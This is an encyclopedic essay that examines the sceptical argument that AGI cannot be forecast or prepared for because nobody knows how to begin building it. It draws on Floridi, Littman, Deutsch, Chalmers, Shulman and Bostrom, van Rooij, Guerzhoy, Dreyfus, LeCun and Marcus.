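# Scepticism about near-term AGI and the argument from an unknown starting point

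## The argument from an unknown starting point

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or surpasses people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build one, and some sceptics argue that speculating about it is unproductive. They say nobody knows how to begin building AGI, so nobody can tell whether or when it will arrive. The philosopher Luciano Floridi stated this premise in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022): "We have no idea how we might begin to engineer some true AI." *Conversation with Michael Littman* (Kaufman, 2017) summarised a similar view held by Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, that AGI was still many breakthroughs away and so nobody could productively work on its risks yet.

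Floridi's sentence goes back almost unchanged to his essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), which the New Savanna blog post *Philosophy doesn't do nuance* (2017) quotes at length. He used it again in a 2022 text that mentions the language model GPT-3 as another example of a mere machine.

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody knows a starting point for AGI or a pathway to it.
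2. Without a starting point or a pathway, nobody can estimate whether or when AGI will arrive.
3. Without such an estimate, or without a known design, speculation about AGI and preparation for it are unproductive.

Floridi and Littman both skip the step of arguing that no estimate is possible because the route is unknown. Floridi goes straight from the missing start to the advice that people should not lose sleep over very intelligent machines, and Littman goes straight from the missing breakthroughs to the conclusion that research is futile. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng makes the step more plainly in a remark cited in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023). He dismissed worries about advanced AI because the "future is so uncertain" that nobody can meaningfully consider them.

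Premise 3 therefore has two independent supports. Ng appeals to the lack of an estimate, and Littman appeals to the lack of a design. A sound estimate would answer Ng's objection but not Littman's.

A pathway is a sequence of technical steps that people believe will lead from present systems to AGI. One candidate is "prosaic AGI", a phrase Kaufman took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It means AGI built with current techniques, chiefly deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward), without learning anything new about how intelligence works. Littman told Kaufman that he did not think this was possible. Premise 1 therefore means that nobody knows any pathway to be right, even though people have proposed some.

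A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI, or some stated milestone, arrives. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy writes it as pr(AGI by year X), the chance that AGI exists by each year X. The distribution can be very wide. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by one date and a 90% chance by a date a century later still has a timeline, though it isn't very useful for planning. Premise 2 is therefore a strong claim. Most forecasters would agree that nobody knows the year, but a sceptic who accepts premise 2 as written thinks that nobody has grounds for even a distribution this wide.

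Definitions of AGI also vary. Floridi uses "true AI", "strong AI" and "AGI" interchangeably and illustrates the idea with film robots. Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* (2021) defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

### Four meanings of "starting point"

The phrase "starting point" can refer to four different things, and the argument changes with each of them.

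A starting point can mean a theory of intelligence to build from. Floridi has this sense in mind when he adds that people understand very little of how their own brains and intelligence work. Without such a theory, engineers would have to copy intelligence without knowing what produces it. This bears on premise 1, because the missing theory is a reason to think that nobody knows how to begin.

"Starting point" can also mean AI's present position relative to the goal. Floridi's example is a person who climbs a tree to reach the moon, an image he believes he owes to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The climber gets a few metres nearer the moon but can go no further by that route. LessWrong's overview of AGI scepticism includes a common argument of this kind, that all existing AI is narrow and there is no sign of progress towards general AI. Doubt about the present position bears on premise 1,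 since nobody can call a route a pathway without knowing that it leads towards the goal. It bears equally on premise 2, because if today's systems may have reached the end of their route, their rate of improvement is no guide to the distance that remains.

A third meaning is the design of the first AGI. In an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, Littman compared proposals for specific safety mechanisms to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of the car. He also told Kaufman that nobody yet knows anything about what AGI would look like. This ignorance bears on premise 3 but hardly on premise 2, because a person could be certain that cars will arrive within ten years without knowing where to put the airbag.

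Forecasters also use the phrase in a fourth sense, which sceptics seldom intend, to mean the date from which they count the effort to build AGI. Davidson's method treats each stretch of that effort as a trial that has so far failed, and one of its four inputs is a "regime start-time", when the trials begin. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the simplest case in its explanation of the method, *Grokking semi-informative priors*. If serious work began with the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and each calendar year is one trial, then 65 trials had failed by 2021, and that number goes into the estimate for 2022. Counting from 2000 would give 21 failures. The choice of date affects only premise 2. Uncertainty about the date is also much milder than the other kinds of ignorance, since the dispute is over which of several known dates to use.

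A sceptic who shows that we are ignorant in one of these senses has not shown that we are ignorant in the others. Prosaic AGI is the clearest example, since by definition it would be built without a new theory of intelligence. Anyone who thinks it feasible can accept everything Floridi says about the brain and still reject premise 1. Conversely, even with a complete theory of intelligence, it might be unclear which design engineers would build first, and Littman's point about airbags would still hold.

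### Three claims that the argument does not make

The argument is distinct from the claim that AGI is impossible, though people often treat the two as the same. Floridi writes that true AI involves no contradiction and is therefore logically possible, and he complains that people confuse "will never happen" with "is impossible". He attributes the impossibility view to "AItheists", who hold that computers only manipulate symbols by rule and so cannot think, and he considers them as mistaken as the believers. The two claims also conflict, because a proof that AGI is impossible would make the chance of its arrival zero in every year, and premise 2 rules out that kind of estimate.

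The claim that AGI is far off is harder to separate from the argument from an unknown starting point, because the same people tend to make both. Littman thinks that human-level machines will probably come eventually, but that they are very far off in both time and the conceptual work remaining. His timeline in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, which assumes that no global catastrophe halts progress, gave roughly human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. When a reader noticed that the probability rose by 40 percentage points in twelve years, Littman admitted that he had mostly been "cheeky" about 2050. He had taken the year from a graph of progress on 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. The best algorithms need time proportional to c to the power n for a problem with n variables. Researchers had steadily lowered c, and a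 straight line through the falling values passed below 1 in 2050. He added that he put little stake in predicting the future from such a graph.

Anyone who says AGI is "far off" is making a forecast, even without giving a number, because they assign little probability to the near future and more to later dates or to no date at all. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, quoted on LessWrong, doubts that AGI will happen "in the next couple of centuries", which is a confident claim about each of roughly two hundred years. Floridi goes further. He criticises experts for hedging with "not yet" or "not for a long time" and says that true AI is not going to happen, which is a forecast with a probability close to zero for every year.

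None of these writers can therefore hold premise 2 without qualification. A sceptic can qualify it by saying that nobody can estimate when AGI will arrive, but that enough breakthroughs are missing to rule out the next few decades. This keeps the claim that AGI is far off but gives up the claim that no estimate is possible, and the sceptic must then explain how anyone can count breakthroughs that nobody has made. Alternatively, the sceptic can keep premise 2 unqualified and drop the claim that AGI is far off. The sceptic then has no basis for saying that AGI is either near or remote.

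Floridi does not make the third claim, that AGI would be harmless. He agrees that humanity would be in deep trouble if some ultraintelligence appeared, but he puts that possibility on a level with the arrival of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Littman does think the danger is small. In the same interview, he put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction at "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a negligible quantity. But his case against present-day safety research does not depend on that judgement, which concerns what AI would do.

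A 2009 meeting shows that experts can be very sceptical without any of the three premises. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. They worked in three groups, on long-term concerns about pace and control, on shorter-term problems, and on ethics and law. In February 2009 they met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

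The interim report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) records overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers; a "coming singularity"; and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". This is a rough probability judgement, more about what might follow from advanced AI than about when AGI will arrive. Despite their scepticism, the panelists shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The chairs wrote that technical work would likely improve understanding of how probable such events are.

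In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency to act and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that much longer project to the same panel.

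### How two surveys classify the objection

The sceptics' opponents have catalogued the argument but discussed it only briefly. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts objections to AI risk into six groups. He lists "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" among objections about priorities, alongside "Too Far" and "Something Else is More Important". He puts two claims that people confuse with the argument, "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic", in a separate group for technical objections. He also splits off part of the argument, the view that nobody can do safety research without a superintelligent system to experiment on, and lists it in a third group as "AI Safety Can't be Done Today".

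In his entry on the missing path, Yampolskiy describes the objection in one sentence and replies in two. He concedes that there may be no obvious path, compares the objection to "Too Far", and answers premise 3 by saying that people will need all the time available to develop safety mechanisms. He then touches on premise 1, noting that the leading systems did not yet seem to be hitting limits, provided that developers could find the computing power for larger models. He does not say in the entry whether anyone can estimate when AGI will arrive without knowing the path to it.

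Yampolskiy and the independent researcher Vemir Ambartsoumean arranged their 2023 survey by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". They discuss the missing path in a section called "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", which cites Kaufman's conversation with Littman among other sources. Their reply repeats the one from 2021 nearly word for word and adds that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has to come before the systems. Elsewhere they answer premise 3 more directly, arguing that it may be possible to prepare for something even if it is hard to predict.

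Both surveys were written by committed opponents of scepticism, and this shows in how they present it. Yampolskiy likens some sceptics to climate change deniers, and he acknowledges that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit if his field grew. He quotes the AAAI panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion but leaves out the next sentence, in which the panelists call for more research. The 2023 heading also changes what Littman said. He told Kaufman that nobody can do useful work on the problem yet, which a person can believe while still worrying a good deal about it.

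## Whether intelligence must be understood before it can be built

Floridi treats the lack of a theory of intelligence as a reason to think nobody knows how to begin, but in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015) he does not argue that a theory has to come first. He adds an account of how machines can succeed without any intelligence. People have filled the world with devices and data that suit computers, so a computer with a large memory and a good algorithm can land an aircraft or find the quickest way home. In his view, a machine that outdoes people at such tasks is no closer to thinking than a dishwasher is.

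David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computation, argues in his essay "Creative Blocks" (2012) that the laws of physics imply AGI is possible, since a universal computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. Yet he thinks the field "has made no progress whatever" in six decades, a remark quoted in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. His reason, given in a 2011 passage reproduced in *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, is that "we do not understand how creativity works". He expects the programming to be fairly easy once philosophers or scientists solve that problem.

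Deutsch argues that theory must come first because programmers cannot specify the output of a creative program in advance. They can say what a chess program should do and then write code until it does it. But by creativity Deutsch means producing new explanations, and nobody can write down an explanation that nobody has thought of. He also denies that programmers could extract new explanations from data, because he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that theories are guesses, which evidence can test but cannot generate. Testing the finished program does not help either, because an observer who sees it produce some piece of knowledge cannot tell how much of that knowledge was already in the input. If all this is right, engineers who proceed by trial and error can neither specify what they are trying to build nor recognise when they have built it.

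However, Deutsch means something unusual by AGI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises one of his talks, including the points that AGIs are people and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Replying to a test proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Deutsch said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. A system could therefore match people at every cognitive task and still fall short of AGI in his sense. If AGI is instead defined by performance on tasks, much of Deutsch's argument does not apply, but the doubt about whether trial and error could ever find such a system remains.

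### Evolution had no theory

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) builds on this to argue from two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can too, before long. Engineers have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should manage it much faster. Chalmers adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so an opponent has to claim that evolution needed supernatural help, non-mechanical processes or extraordinary luck.

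Chalmers wrote that the main bottleneck to human-level AI was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close to finding them. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers. They estimate that this would take more computing power than another century of Moore's law would supply, unless someone found enormous savings. The second is that evolution's success is evidence about how hard the problem is, because workable designs can't be very rare if a blind search found one. This argument also assumes that a problem evolution could solve is not extremely hard for engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom point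 out that any optimism about engineers needs separate support.

Their main worry is that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. If only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would still look back and find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody is around to observe the failures. The fact that humans evolved therefore doesn't seem to show whether intelligence is easy or nearly impossible to evolve.

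Whether it is unable to do so depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a chosen class of observers. Suppose the class includes everyone in the rooms. All of them would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails and has a probability of 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails a hundred times as likely before you look at the room number, and the two factors cancel to leave even odds.

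The self-sampling assumption (SSA) formalises the worry about a selection effect in the case of evolution. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, our own evolution is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because every member of the class sees a planet where evolution succeeded, whether success was common or rare. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), however, the hypothesis that evolution is easy becomes about 10^1000 times as likely, because it would produce about that many times as many planets with observers like us. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore largely dismiss the selection effect. But the same reasoning makes a person certain that the universe holds infinitely many observers like them, provided they began with any non-zero probability of it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so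 little evidence.

Those who prefer the self-sampling assumption (SSA) need evidence that the selection effect could not have produced, and other animals provide some. Every innovation needed for human intelligence must appear at least once among our ancestors, but it need not appear in any other branch of life. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. Since animals have reached this level of ability several times, the path from early nervous systems to a crow's brain is unlikely to have taken extraordinary luck.

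The evidence has gaps at both ends of that path. The common ancestor already had neurons, and nervous systems of this kind evolved only once, so their origin could have been arbitrarily unlikely. The ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that later brains needed. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, yet all of them use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a shared ancestor. Shulman adds in a set of slides that the ancestor's basic brain plan may, by luck, have been easy to extend. No second species has reached human-level intelligence, which may mean that the last stretch is hard, or only that the first species to finish it takes over the niche and drives its rivals extinct.

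The timing of human evolution provides a separate check on how much luck was involved. If intelligence requires n improbable steps in sequence, each with a small constant chance of happening in any period, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to t^n. Humans appeared after roughly four-fifths of the period in which Earth can support life, so among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it evolves this early is about 0.8^n. For seven steps this is 21%, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. For a hundred steps it is about one in five billion. Observation selection could therefore be hiding a handful of lucky steps but not hundreds, and the model implies with high confidence that at most one occurred after the human and chimpanzee lineages split six million years ago.

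This limits the number of lucky steps without limiting how lucky each one was. Hanson compares the steps to locks that a burglar must pick within an hour. If we hear only about the burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes a million years appears to have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten hours. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SSA the evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. For engineers, it matters most which steps required luck. They can ignore any luck in the chemistry of the first cells, because computers need no cells. They may have to repeat any luck in the design of neurons, although computer models of single neurons already predict the behaviour of real ones fairly well.

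None of this shows that a theory is necessary. Even if minds evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, a process with no theory produced them there. The selection effect is still compatible with the weaker claim that building intelligence without a theory may take far more resources than anyone has.

### Copying a brain

Engineers could also try to copy the brain, the one working example of intelligence they have. Whole brain emulation means simulating a particular brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers sets out a companion argument that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation of it would be AI. Some philosophers deny that a computer could reproduce human thought, including Dreyfus, the source of Floridi's image of the tree and the moon. Chalmers answers that an artificial system could exploit whatever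 physical processes the brain uses, even if they aren't classical computations. John Searle objects that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind, and Chalmers replies that behaviour is enough for this argument. He leaves open the possibility that something non-physical helps to drive the brain, though he sees little evidence for it.

In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out what emulating a brain would require. Technicians would have to scan a brain finely enough to trace its connections, software would have to turn the images into a working model, and a computer would have to run the model. Shulman and Bostrom quote the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed for one neuron. A very simple model needs about 1,000 floating-point operations per second and an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million. A more detailed model, which divides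 each neuron into compartments, needs a thousand to ten thousand times more than the electrically realistic one. For a hundred billion neurons, slightly more than a human brain has, the totals are roughly 10^14, 10^17 and between 10^20 and 10^21 operations per second. The largest supercomputers passed 10^18 in 2022, so processing speed is no longer the obstacle to running the two simpler models, though memory and communication between processors may be.

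Brain scanning is much further behind. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing around half a billion connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Chalmers noted in 2010 that most neuroscientists seemed to find the popular dates for brain emulation too optimistic, and these maps give no reason to think the neuroscientists were wrong.

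Emulating a brain also requires understanding how its neurons work. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986. Decades later, simulations still reproduced only parts of the worm's behaviour, because a wiring diagram does not record how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds. Someone has to discover which of these details matter. But people could have a complete theory of neurons without being able to say what creativity is or why a brain is intelligent. Emulation would therefore bypass the philosophical breakthrough that Deutsch is waiting for, but it would require a great deal of biology that nobody has yet done.

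### Engines before thermodynamics

Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a design that used much less fuel in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not publish his analysis of the maximum efficiency of heat engines until 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's engine, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson firmly established the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. The theory then proved useful to engineers such as Rudolf Diesel, who started from Carnot's analysis when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

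Newcomen built his steam engine without a general theory of heat, but some of the relevant physics was already known. The engine worked because the atmosphere pushed a piston into a partial vacuum, and seventeenth-century experimenters had shown that air has weight and that vacuums can exist. Newcomen could also tell whether his engine worked by measuring how much water it pumped out of the mine. Deutsch claims that AGI has no equivalent test. For some other inventions, the theory did come first. The laser, for example, grew out of Einstein's 1917 theory of how light stimulates atoms to emit more light. The steam engine is a counterexample to any general rule that theory must come first, but it provides little evidence about how often engineers can succeed without one.

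Deep learning is a closer example. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that classified photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, far better than earlier programs. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, attributes this to a well-chosen inductive bias, which is a learning system's built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. The network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits natural images. He cites theoretical analyses of this bias, one of which dates from 2023, eleven years after the network it helps explain.

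Deep learning involves even less understanding than the steam engine did, because Newcomen at least designed the mechanism he could not fully explain. Engineers who train a network choose an architecture, a body of data and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the error falls. Nobody writes the rules by which the finished network recognises a dog. This weakens Deutsch's argument from specification, because it shows that engineers can obtain abilities they could not have specified. He could reply that recognising dogs is not creating explanations. A sceptic who wants to rule out the method in general needs to show that this kind of learning cannot match human thought, whatever data and computers people give it.

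### A proof that learning from people is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that building AGI by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They are mostly cognitive scientists and computer scientists, and they accept that thinking is computation and that AGI is possible in principle.

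Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. A situation s is a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complicated situations can be. For each situation, some set of behaviours B_s, out of all possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. Dr. Ingenia may draw as many samples as she can afford from a distribution D, which pairs situations with what people do in them. From these she must find a program, no longer than some limit K, whose algorithm A satisfies

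Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The right-hand side is the score it would get by guessing, plus a small margin ε(n). She only has to succeed with some probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations grow more complicated, as long as they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier for her in other ways. The data contain no errors or irrelevant detail, she may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Even so, their "Ingenia Theorem" states that the task is intractable, meaning that, on the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no method can reliably do it in a time that grows only as a power of n.

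They prove this by showing that a solution would also solve a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the samples, treating inputs as situations and answers as behaviours, run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best. If the best program clearly beat guessing, the first case would be true. Otherwise, the second would be. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so she cannot have such a method.

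Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind. They describe present systems as at best "decoys" whose likeness to people disappears under rigorous testing.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that the meaning of D changes partway through. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the task, but in the proof it has to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance have no connection with people. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution. Computer scientists have known something close to this since the 1980s, and it does not show whether a machine can learn the distribution of human behaviour.

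He illustrates the gap by substituting other tasks for human behaviour. Since the proof uses no facts about people, the same steps would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which machines did learn to do, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Similarly, SAT, the family of logic puzzles that includes Littman's 3-SAT, is intractable in general, but some kinds of SAT puzzle are easy because of their special structure. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and that alone excludes most of the distributions that the proof has to cover.

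The objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because every idealisation makes Dr. Ingenia's job easier. But requiring her method to work on every distribution makes the job much harder, and the paper doesn't show which effect is larger. Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and showing that it remains hard to learn even for a system with a suitable inductive bias. One might try to show this by arguing that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, including codes designed to resist prediction. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute every algorithm in their heads, and he notes that no learner could predict the output of a secret code, which tells us little about intelligence.

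Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour, and he writes that nobody may ever find a good inductive bias for AGI. Even a repaired proof would apply only to systems that learn by sampling what people do. Evolution did not work that way, and emulation would copy the mechanism instead of inferring it from behaviour.

### What an existence proof establishes

The human brain is an existence proof for general intelligence, meaning an actual case that shows it is possible. This establishes more than the logical possibility that Floridi concedes. His comparison with the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse may suit machines far beyond human ability, of which there are no examples, but it does not suit AGI, because human-level intelligence already exists in billions of brains, which are physical systems that no designer understood. The lack of a theory of intelligence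 therefore does not by itself show that there is no way to begin building AGI.

The brain is much less informative about what AGI would cost or when it might arrive. Both of Chalmers's arguments contain the words "before long", by which he means "within centuries". He supports this timescale by appealing to the general progress of science and the advantages of foresight over blind search. Neither the brain's existence nor its evolution gives a date. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. But people had watched birds fly throughout history, and a forecaster in 1900 could learn no more from them about the date of the first aeroplane than a forecaster in 1500 could.

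## Whether progress in current AI is progress towards AGI

The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not whether today's AI systems are on the way to it. Floridi raises that doubt with his climber in the tree, and here "starting point" means AI's present position relative to the goal. The systems in question are large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text. Developers have since extended them to images, computer use and long chains of reasoning. Their rate of improvement is useful for forecasting AGI only if they are on a route that leads there.

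### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher who became a critic of the field, named the "first-step fallacy" in the 1960s. Hubert Dreyfus used the term for the belief that researchers had been moving steadily towards AI since their earliest programs, and that even a trivial advance therefore brought them closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. In 2012 Hubert Dreyfus wrote that there was no reason to think AI was even possible, in which case talk of incremental progress towards it made no sense. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists the fallacy first among four that make researchers overconfident.

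Height is a fair measure of the monkey's progress, at least up to the top of the tree, but in other cases the measure itself is flawed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them by rules written for chess. It could not have played draughts, yet journalists hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution.

Some small first steps do lead to the goal. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, launched in Massachusetts in March 1926, rose 41 feet, and a monkey in a tall tree could have matched it. What set the rocket apart was its mechanism. It pushed against its own exhaust, so it needed neither a tree nor air, and an equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published in 1903 gives the speed such a machine can gain:

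Δv = v_e ln(m_0/m_1)

Here v_e is the exhaust speed, m_0 the rocket's mass with fuel and m_1 its mass without. Engineers could use this equation to calculate how much fuel a moon flight would take. Goddard published such a calculation in 1919, before he had flown any liquid-fuelled rocket.

The inference from a good result to progress towards AGI therefore needs two supports. The mechanism behind the result must be one that general intelligence also relies on, and there must be some reason to expect it to keep working as engineers extend it. In terms of probability, a benchmark score should change someone's mind by the ratio

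P(score | the route leads to AGI) / P(score | the route is a dead end).

If a special-purpose program could have got the same score just as easily, the score is no evidence either way about progress towards AGI. The evidence for progress is stronger when one system, without modification, improves at many tasks its builders did not have in mind, or when it still performs well after the familiar features of a task are changed. Dreyfus's point rebuts a bad argument that current AI is on the right route, but it gives no reason to think the route is wrong.

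Dreyfus separately argued that progress in AI was not progress towards general intelligence, because the field kept having early successes and then stagnating. Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Dreyfus also taught, replied in a scathing memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus had not addressed how he was measuring progress or how much of it he would accept as a refutation. He noted that Dreyfus wrote about computer chess as if nothing had happened since a child beat an unfinished program in 1960, and that a machine beat Dreyfus himself while Dreyfus's paper was in press. He also objected that the failure of one algorithm does not show that a problem is unsolvable, and that the failure of one generation of computers does not show what a machine with a million times the capacity could do.

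That last question proved to be a good one. Neural networks had existed for decades, and Mitchell attributes their success after 2010 to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Papert had by then made the error he complained of. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Marvin Minsky proved that simple neural networks could solve only limited kinds of problem, and guessed that networks with more layers, like those in today's systems, would be no more fruitful.

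Papert was right that a slow period is poor evidence of a dead end. But his claim that the performance of machines was enough to demonstrate steady progress relied on the evidence that Bar-Hillel's fallacy puts in doubt. The chess programs of the 1960s did keep improving, and they led to Deep Blue. Not all of AI's founders shared Papert's indignation. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepted the brothers' history of the field as roughly correct and said he had always thought AI likely to be a difficult scientific problem.

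### The case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models lack the most important part of an intelligent system, which he calls a world model. A world model predicts how the world will change if the system takes a given action. In his paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a system with a world model plans by predicting the outcomes of different sequences of actions and choosing the sequence with the best one. A language model instead produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun also argues that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, since a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through their eyes as the largest text collections contain.

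He adds an argument about errors. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, then an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and one of 10,000 tokens has about one chance in 22,000. However, this calculation assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model can never recover. Newer models check and correct their work, and the tasks they can complete have lengthened from minutes to hours. The argument still describes what happens when a model fails to notice its mistake, but it does not show that long answers must go wrong.

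The hardest part of LeCun's programme is hierarchical planning. Someone in New York who wants to be in Paris plans first to get to the airport, then to find a taxi, then to stand up and walk to the door. They never plan the whole journey in muscle movements. LeCun says nobody knows how to make a machine learn these levels of description for itself. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models. Earlier that year, his group at Meta had released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and, after about 62 hours of robot recordings, could plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. The result is promising, but moving objects around a table is a narrow task. Anyone who takes it as a step towards AGI needs the same evidence about mechanisms that LeCun asks for in the case of language models.

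The psychologist Gary Marcus has a different complaint, that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data. In experiments he published in 1998, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. People who see such examples conclude that the output is the same as the input. The network failed on odd numbers because it had never seen a 1 in the last place. Modern networks are much larger, but similar failures have occurred in very strong systems. In 2022 researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any person. The program beat KataGo in more than nine games in ten with a strategy that human amateurs can easily defeat. Marcus wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Mitchell makes a related point about "shortcut learning", in which a network learns statistical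 associations that give right answers for the wrong reasons.

Two more barriers concern how models learn. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills while in use. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after release, so it keeps what it works out during a task only if the surrounding software stores it. Developers can train the model further, but learning new material tends to damage what it learned earlier. Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to learn something. By one common estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, over a hundred thousand times as many.

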